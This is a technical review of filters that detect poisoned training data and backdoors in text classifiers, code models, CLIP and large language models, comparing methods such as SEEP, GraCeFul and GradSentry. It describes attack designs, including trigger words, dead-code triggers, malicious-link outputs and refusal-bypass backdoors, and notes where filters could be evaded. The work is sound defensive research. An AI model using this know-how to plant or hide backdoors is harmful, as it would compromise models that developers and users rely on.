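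A poisoned sample in SCR's reference set could weaken detection in two ways. First, it would raise the threshold. If 29 clean references have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a poisoned one scores 10, the threshold rises from about 2.5 to 5.5, which is still low enough to detect similar poisoned samples. Second, and probably more seriously, SCR could use the poisoned reference to reconstruct other poisoned samples, and subtracting the reconstruction would remove the shift SCR is meant to detect.

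Meta-Sift also selects a clean set automatically. Zeng and colleagues assume that poisoning changes the relation between images and labels, so a model trained only on clean samples should predict the labels of poisoned ones badly. They therefore search for a split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other, and take the clean set from the first part. This reasoning is most convincing for mislabelled images, because a model that has never seen the trigger may still have a low loss on a clean-label poisoned image that is easy to recognise.

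Selecting a clean set is easier than filtering in that the defender can leave out every doubtful image, but the selection must be very accurate. For a 95% chance that 1,000 selected images contain no poison, each can have at most about a 0.005% chance of being poisoned. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, an image chosen at random is 200 times more likely than that to be poisoned.

Han and colleagues tested Meta-Sift as a filter by discarding the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images it ranked least likely to be clean. Across nine tests of clean-label attacks without triggers, the average number of poisoned images discarded ranged from 24 to 105 out of 500, compared with 10 expected by chance. The ranking was therefore better than chance at finding poisoned images, but it left most of them among the remaining 49,000.

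## Filters for text, code and large models, 2018 to 2026

Many filters for image classifiers depend on properties that text or language models lack. STRIP blends two photographs by averaging their pixels, but averaging two sentences doesn't produce text a model can read. Activation clustering and SCAn look for poisoned samples within one label, but a model that generates text has no such labels, because each output is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A text trigger also doesn't need a fixed position. An attacker can rewrite whole sentences in the style of the Bible, leaving no single suspicious word.

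### Text classifiers

The first tests on text avoided most of these difficulties by using classifiers. In 2018, Chen and colleagues took positive film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end and labelled them negative. Activation clustering separated these reviews from the genuine negative ones without error when 10% of the class was poisoned. They then ran a topic model on each cluster to find words that tend to occur together. It found words such as "bad" and "dull" in the larger cluster, which had 4,798 reviews. In the smaller one, which had 479, it found the signature along with "good" and "fun", which would make an analyst suspicious of supposedly negative reviews. An invented word that appears nowhere else is about the easiest trigger for a text filter to detect.

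Two run-time detectors from 2021 change the words in an input instead of blending it with another. STRIP-ViTA, an extension of STRIP, replaces some of the words, while RAP inserts a chosen word and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Both need class probabilities. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, consider such methods impractical for models that generate text, because these models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary at every step.

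CUBE, a filter from 2022, carries over more easily because it needs only representations. It trains a model on the suspect data, clusters the model's representations of the samples by density and discards the small, compact clusters. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses CUBE to collect suspected samples and estimates the trigger from them, but doesn't measure how many are poisoned.

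He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, combine clustering with a signal from the course of training. Their filter needs no clean reference data:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the suspect data for three epochs. After each epoch, record the probability *p* that it gives to each sample's dataset label.
2. Calculate each sample's average inverse doubt, μ = (1/E) Σₑ 1/(1 − pₑ), where *E* is the number of epochs.
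3. Take the 1% of samples with the highest averages as seeds.
4. Add the five nearest neighbours of each seed in representation space, then the neighbours of those, and so on.
5. Stop when the newly added samples lie in a region where the seeds are very sparse, and discard everything collected.

The inverse in step 2 exaggerates differences between very confident predictions. A sample with probabilities of 0.9, 0.999 and 0.9999 scores about 3,670, while one that stays at 0.99 scores only 100. An ordinary average would rank the second sample higher. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with a trigger made of synonyms, the filter missed 37% of the poison and flagged 46% of the clean samples when its seeds were chosen by the ordinary average. With the inverse, it missed 9.5% of the poison and flagged 5.7% of the clean samples.

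He and colleagues tested SEEP on four datasets with 20% of all training samples poisoned. It missed at most 0.1% of the poisoned samples when the trigger was a rare word or an inserted sentence. The table shows results for the harder triggers, which change the grammar of the whole sentence or several of its words. The last column is needed because these changes also mislead models with no backdoor.

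| Dataset and trigger | Missed by activation clustering | Missed by SEEP | Clean samples flagged by SEEP | Attack success after SEEP | Attack success, model never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), grammar | 31.9% | 0.1% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Film reviews (SST-2), synonyms | 90.7% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 29.4% | 22.4% |
| Offensive posts (OLID), grammar | 21.9% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
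| Offensive posts (OLID), synonyms | 14.4% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 76.9% | 49.6% |
| News topics (AG News), grammar | 99.9% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
| News topics (AG News), synonyms | 99.95% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Question and answer pairs (QNLI), grammar | 30.4% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Question and answer pairs (QNLI), synonyms | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 15.6% | 13.4% |

Activation clustering did far worse here than on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, even though He and colleagues gave it the number of samples to discard. On news topics it missed over 99% of the poisoned samples, even when the trigger was a rare word. One likely reason is that clean text can also form outlying groups. A plot of the film-review data showed two such groups, and the representations alone did not show which one was poisoned. SEEP uses its seed samples to identify the poisoned group.

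The synonym attack on film reviews also shows that some leftover samples are less harmful than others. SEEP missed about 1,280 poisoned reviews, but they raised the attack success rate only from 22.4% to 29.4%. When He and colleagues poisoned 1% of the same dataset, about 670 reviews, and used no filter, the attack succeeded 83.9% of the time. In the reviews that SEEP missed, the synonyms had probably produced only a weak trigger.

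### Spectral signatures for code

Attackers have unusual freedom with code because they can change how a program looks without changing what it does. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) studied models that summarise Python functions in a sentence. Their triggers were a fixed piece of dead code (code that has no effect), dead code generated at random from a grammar, and variables renamed to suit each function. They gave every poisoned function the same summary, that it loaded safely from the disk. Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

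The spectral signatures method originally scored samples along a single direction. Researchers who use it on code usually take the top ten directions and discard 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples. Le and colleagues tried 28 combinations of the number of directions, the model that produces the representations and the share of data to discard. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones they found.

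| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 0% → 0% | 98.3% → 28.1% | 100% → 42.1% |
| Random dead code | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4.3% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Renamed variables | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39.0% → 13.7% |

Le and colleagues count the usual settings as suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, though the attack success rate differs in only five. The improvement is large in some scenarios, but a defender couldn't have found the best settings this way, because it requires retraining a model for each combination of settings and testing it with the attacker's trigger.

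Le and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that a defender could use. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate was 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with one to three. They recommend few directions at higher poison rates, but the evidence for this is weak because the differences are well within the margins of error. The average success rates with few and many directions were 75.9% and 82.2% at 5% poisoning, and 90.1% and 91.7% at 10%.

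They also found that recall (the true positive rate) was a poor guide to how well an attack worked after filtering. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was only 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.76 for the share of retained samples that are clean. Part of this difference arises because recall doesn't take the poison rate into account. A filter that misses 10% of the poisoned samples leaves ten times as many when the poison rate is 10% as when it is 1%, but its recall is 90% in both cases.

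It can't explain everything, however. If *p* is the poison rate, *R* the recall and *r* the share of data discarded, the share of retained samples that are clean is

1 − p(1 − R)/(1 − r)

With *p* and *r* fixed, this measure rises and falls with recall, so the two must rank filters in the same order. At a poison rate of 5%, only *r* varied, between 10% and 15%, yet the reported correlations were −0.05 and 0.57. That variation seems too small to explain the gap. A defender can't compute either measure, because both require knowing which samples are poisoned.

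A small test on a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, was less encouraging. With 1% of the data poisoned, the best settings reduced the success rate of attacks using random dead code from 100% to 50%, and of those using renamed variables from 25% to 12.5%. These rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from very few test samples. Attacks using fixed dead code still succeeded every time, even though the filter had removed more than 90% of the poison and only 0.08% to 0.09% of the retained data was poisoned.

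### Captioned images: when rarity helps the filter

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* studies CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), which learns from captioned images on the web rather than from class labels or written answers. CLIP trains one network for images and another for text, so that a picture and its caption get similar representations. The main attack pasted a 16-by-16-pixel patch onto some images and replaced their captions with phrases such as "a photo of a banana". Poisoning 0.01% of the dataset, or roughly 230 of about 2.3 million captioned images, made the model classify every patched test image as a banana.

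At this rate, poisoned samples no longer form a visible group. The filter takes random batches of 1,024 images, and on average only one batch in ten contains even one of the 230. That image lies far from the clean images around it. Let d(q) be the distance from image *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the batch. The simplified local outlier factor compares this distance with the same distance for each of its neighbours *o*:

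score(q) = (1/k) Σₒ d(q)/d(o)

An image whose 16th-nearest neighbour is 40 units away, in an area where that distance is usually 20, scores 2, the ratio of the two distances. An ordinary image scores about 1. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data fill locally.

The table gives AUROCs for DAO and two older methods, along with the attack success rate before and after discarding the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retraining. The image network was a ResNet-50.

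| Trigger | Poison rate | Anti-backdoor learning | Cognitive Distillation | DAO | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 100% → 0% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 95.0% → 0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 78.7% → 9.6% |
| Warped image | 0.1% | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 83.8% → 0.5% |
| Blended picture | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 75.9% → 0.6% |
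| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 74.7% → 15.0% |

Low loss is a poor signal here because CLIP's loss for an image depends on which other images are in the same batch. DAO is also much faster than Cognitive Distillation, taking 15 minutes to score the dataset on four graphics processors, compared with more than 11 hours.

Spectral signatures and SCAn get weaker as poison becomes rarer, whereas this filter benefits from rarity. It should weaken as poison becomes more common, because once a batch contains more than 16 poisoned images, about 1.6% of the batch, a poisoned image's 16th nearest neighbour can also be poisoned. The distances fell sharply as the poisoned share of a batch rose, although the study reports that the method still works at rates of up to 10%.

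Results were worse with a vision transformer. DAO's AUROC was 0.71 against the attack that left captions unchanged, but that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. A defender can avoid the problem by filtering with a ResNet and then training any network on the remaining data.

The filter also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in the original dataset, all with the same caption, that nobody had planted. The researchers searched for a trigger pattern and recovered one that they identify with the cake. When pasted onto ordinary test images, it worked 92.4% of the time on their own model and 98.9% of the time on a public model trained on a related dataset. They call this an unintentional backdoor. The success rates alone are not strong evidence of one, since an attacker can compute an effective patch for a model without a backdoor, but the repeated picture gives a plausible cause.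 The finding also fits Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that it is impossible to distinguish a planted trigger from an accident of data collection using the data alone.

### GraCeFul: clustering gradients before training

Training a large language model once just to filter its fine-tuning data can take more compute than any other part of the defence. GraCeFul, a filter by Wu and colleagues, avoids this by computing each sample's gradient on the model before fine-tuning. The model has not yet learned the trigger at that point, so the filter's signal is how each sample would change the model.

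Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned to answer questions, with 10% of the training samples poisoned. The triggers were rare words such as "cf" and "tq", a sentence about a 3D film, or ordinary words placed in two parts of the prompt. In every attack, the poisoned answer was the correct answer followed by the same invitation to click on a malicious link.

GraCeFul works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of a sample's loss with respect to the output layer, which turns the final representation into a score for each token. This gives a grid with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per number in the representation.
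2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of waves. JPEG compression does the same to photographs.
3. Keep only the slowest waves, 1/64 of the total, and reduce them to 32 numbers per sample.
4. Divide all the samples into two clusters according to the angles between these vectors, and discard the smaller cluster.

Wu and colleagues chose the transform because earlier work had found that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks when learning is measured in terms of such waves. The meaning of a slow wave is less clear in this grid, because neighbouring rows belong to tokens that merely have consecutive numbers in the vocabulary, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object.

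GraCeFul nevertheless caught at least 98.4% of the poisoned samples on three of the four question-answering datasets, and between 87% and 89% on the fourth, WebQA. The published scores imply that it flagged no clean samples in any of these tests. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was always 0%. CUBE caught all the poisoned samples but discarded so many clean ones that, with the rare-word trigger, accuracy on WebQA fell from 47.2% to 38.1%, compared with 45.7% for GraCeFul. On one dataset, GraCeFul took 40 minutes and CUBE 114, while ordinary fine-tuning took 252.

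The choice of layer matters. When Wu and colleagues used gradients from the first attention layer instead, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

### GradSentry: a score for each sample

GraCeFul always returns two clusters and discards one. It resembles activation clustering but lacks that method's tests for poison. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each sample separately. It uses the same output-layer gradient but omits the cosine transform, and it keeps only the first eighth of the rows and of the columns to save time.

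Any grid of numbers can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. GradSentry takes the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and converts them into shares that add up to one:

pⱼ = σⱼ / Σₗ σₗ

The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. With k = 16,

H = −(1/log k) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

The score is near 0 if one pattern dominates the gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong, and a high score is suspicious. With only four singular values, strengths of 9, 1, 0 and 0 would give 0.23, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give 0.92.

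To set the threshold, GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores. It finds the peak nearest 0, which should be the clean samples, and the peak nearest 1, which should be the poison. The threshold is the score at the curve's lowest point between them. If the curve has no clear pair of peaks, because there are few samples or no poison, the threshold is 0.7.

The fallback threshold of 0.7 suits Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, whose best thresholds were around 0.70. The best thresholds for Vicuna and Pythia were often around 0.80, so using 0.7 for them would discard more clean samples than necessary.

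Zhao and colleagues compared the three filters on Llama-2-7B. The table covers the rare-word trigger at a poison rate of 10%, and the same datasets without poison. The first three result columns give the share of poisoned samples caught and the share of clean samples flagged. The share of clean samples flagged is calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry | CUBE, no poison | GraCeFul, no poison | GradSentry, no poison |
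|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 20% | 88.5% / 0% | 100% / 8.9% | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 34% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.04% | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 100% / 44% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.1% | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 100% / 9% | 99.4% / 0% | 100% / 0.6% | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

CUBE flags almost the same share of clean samples whether or not the data is poisoned, so it probably discards natural subgroups in both cases. GraCeFul flags no clean samples when the data is poisoned but discards nearly half of WebQA when there is no poison. Defenders rarely know whether their data is poisoned, which is the best argument for GradSentry.

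GradSentry also caught every poisoned sample at all poisoning rates tested, from 1% to 90%. The clustering filters discard the smaller group, so above 50% they discard the clean samples.

### What a success rate of zero can hide

WebQA is the hardest of the four datasets for GradSentry. Its recall there is 100%, and its F1, a combination of recall *R* and precision *P*, is 71.5%. The definition is

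F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

With R = 1, this gives a precision of 0.715/1.285, or about 56%. Of every 1,000 samples, 100 are poisoned and the filter flags about 180, so it discards about 80 of the 900 clean ones. Discarding these clean samples did no visible harm, as the fine-tuned model answered 39.7% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 39.4% without a filter.

GraCeFul missed 11.5% of the poisoned samples in the same test, and the attack success rate was also 0%. WebQA has 3,401 training samples, so about 39 of the 340 poisoned ones remained, evidently too few to create the backdoor. An attack success rate of 0% therefore doesn't show that a filter found all the poisoned samples. This rate is also a lower bound, since it counts only answers that exactly match the expected text.

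On a larger dataset, a filter that misses a similar share of the poisoned samples can fail to stop the attack. In Le and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-Coder, the filter missed less than 10% of the samples poisoned with fixed dead code, and the attack still succeeded every time. Their dataset, CodeSearchNet, contains hundreds of thousands of Python functions, so probably a few hundred poisoned ones remained. The models and attacks also differ, but the number of poisoned samples left is the obvious difference.

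### One model and one malicious sentence

All the detection rates for GradSentry come from Llama-2-7B. Zhao and colleagues plotted the scores for six other models and saw similar gaps between clean and poisoned samples, but did not report how many samples the filter would have caught. Their main tests trained only a small set of added weights, but they also tested fine-tuning all the model's weights. The detection scores in the two settings are identical to the last digit, as one would expect if the filter scored the same samples with the same model before training, so the full fine-tuning result isn't a second test of detection.

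The more serious limitation is that every attack appends the same malicious sentence. The gradient of the output layer is a sum over the tokens *t* in the sample:

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ

Here pₜ is the model's prediction for the next token, eₜ marks the token that actually follows, and hₜ is the representation at that point. One token contributes one pattern. If the loss covers only the answer, a one-token answer scores 0, and each further token the model fails to predict can add another pattern. An unexpected sentence after a short factual answer should raise the score whatever the trigger is.

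The results fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues tested four triggers, including questions rewritten in the style of the Bible, and F1 varied little between them, from 69.7% to 73.4% on WebQA and from 99.8% to 99.9% on FreebaseQA. GradSentry may therefore be detecting the malicious sentence more than the backdoor. This would make it robust to unusual triggers but vulnerable to an attacker who wants a less conspicuous output, such as a wrong date or a subtly insecure line of code. These experiments don't show how long but honest answers would score.

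Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade their own filter. They added harmless sentences to the prompt and put the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious sentence. GradSentry still caught every poisoned sample, which they attribute to the attack leaving the malicious sentence in place, where it dominates the gradient. They did not test an attacker who searches directly for poisoned text with a low score.

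### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers have tested most of these filters at poison rates of at least 1%. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, created a backdoor in their largest model with 250 documents, which made up a share of its training text about 6,000 times smaller than 1%.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025) reports experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result. An attacker who can plant a fixed number of samples therefore has no reason to avoid large datasets,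 and tests of filters on small datasets cover less of the problem.

The gap is narrower in absolute numbers. At a poison rate of 1%, the question-answering datasets contain 34 to 50 poisoned samples, compared with 250 for Souly and colleagues. The larger difference is in the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were the same length, there would be about 155 million of them. At a false positive rate of 0.06%, GradSentry's lowest on data without poison, a filter would discard about 93,000 clean documents to catch 250 poisoned ones.

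Losing 0.06% of the training text would hardly matter, even though a precision of 0.3% means that nearly all the removed documents would be clean. The computation is also feasible. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, a single processor could score 155 million documents in 36 to 90 days. Longer documents would take more time, but a developer could divide the work among many machines.

The filter doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. Removing 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, which were too few to create the backdoor. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. The filter would then have to catch 90% of 1,000 documents, or 99% of 10,000, to leave 100. These figures assume that the documents it misses are no more effective than the rest.

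Choosing the threshold is harder. A group of 250 scores among 155 million makes no visible peak, so GradSentry would find no valley and would fall back on a threshold of 0.7. Cluster-based filters would have a similar problem, because so small a group would not show up as one of the two main clusters. The local method for captioned images is a better guide for this setting, since it needed poisoned samples to be rare and found about 230 among 2.3 million. However, poisoned text may not be as isolated in representation space as a patched photograph.

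The attacker's choice of output also affects how easily a filter can detect poisoned samples. In the gibberish attack, each poisoned document ended in 400 to 900 random tokens, which almost any measure of unlikely text should detect. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after the trigger. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned samples. Those samples consist of ordinary English followed by ordinary German, and a web-scale dataset contains many legitimate documents that look the same.
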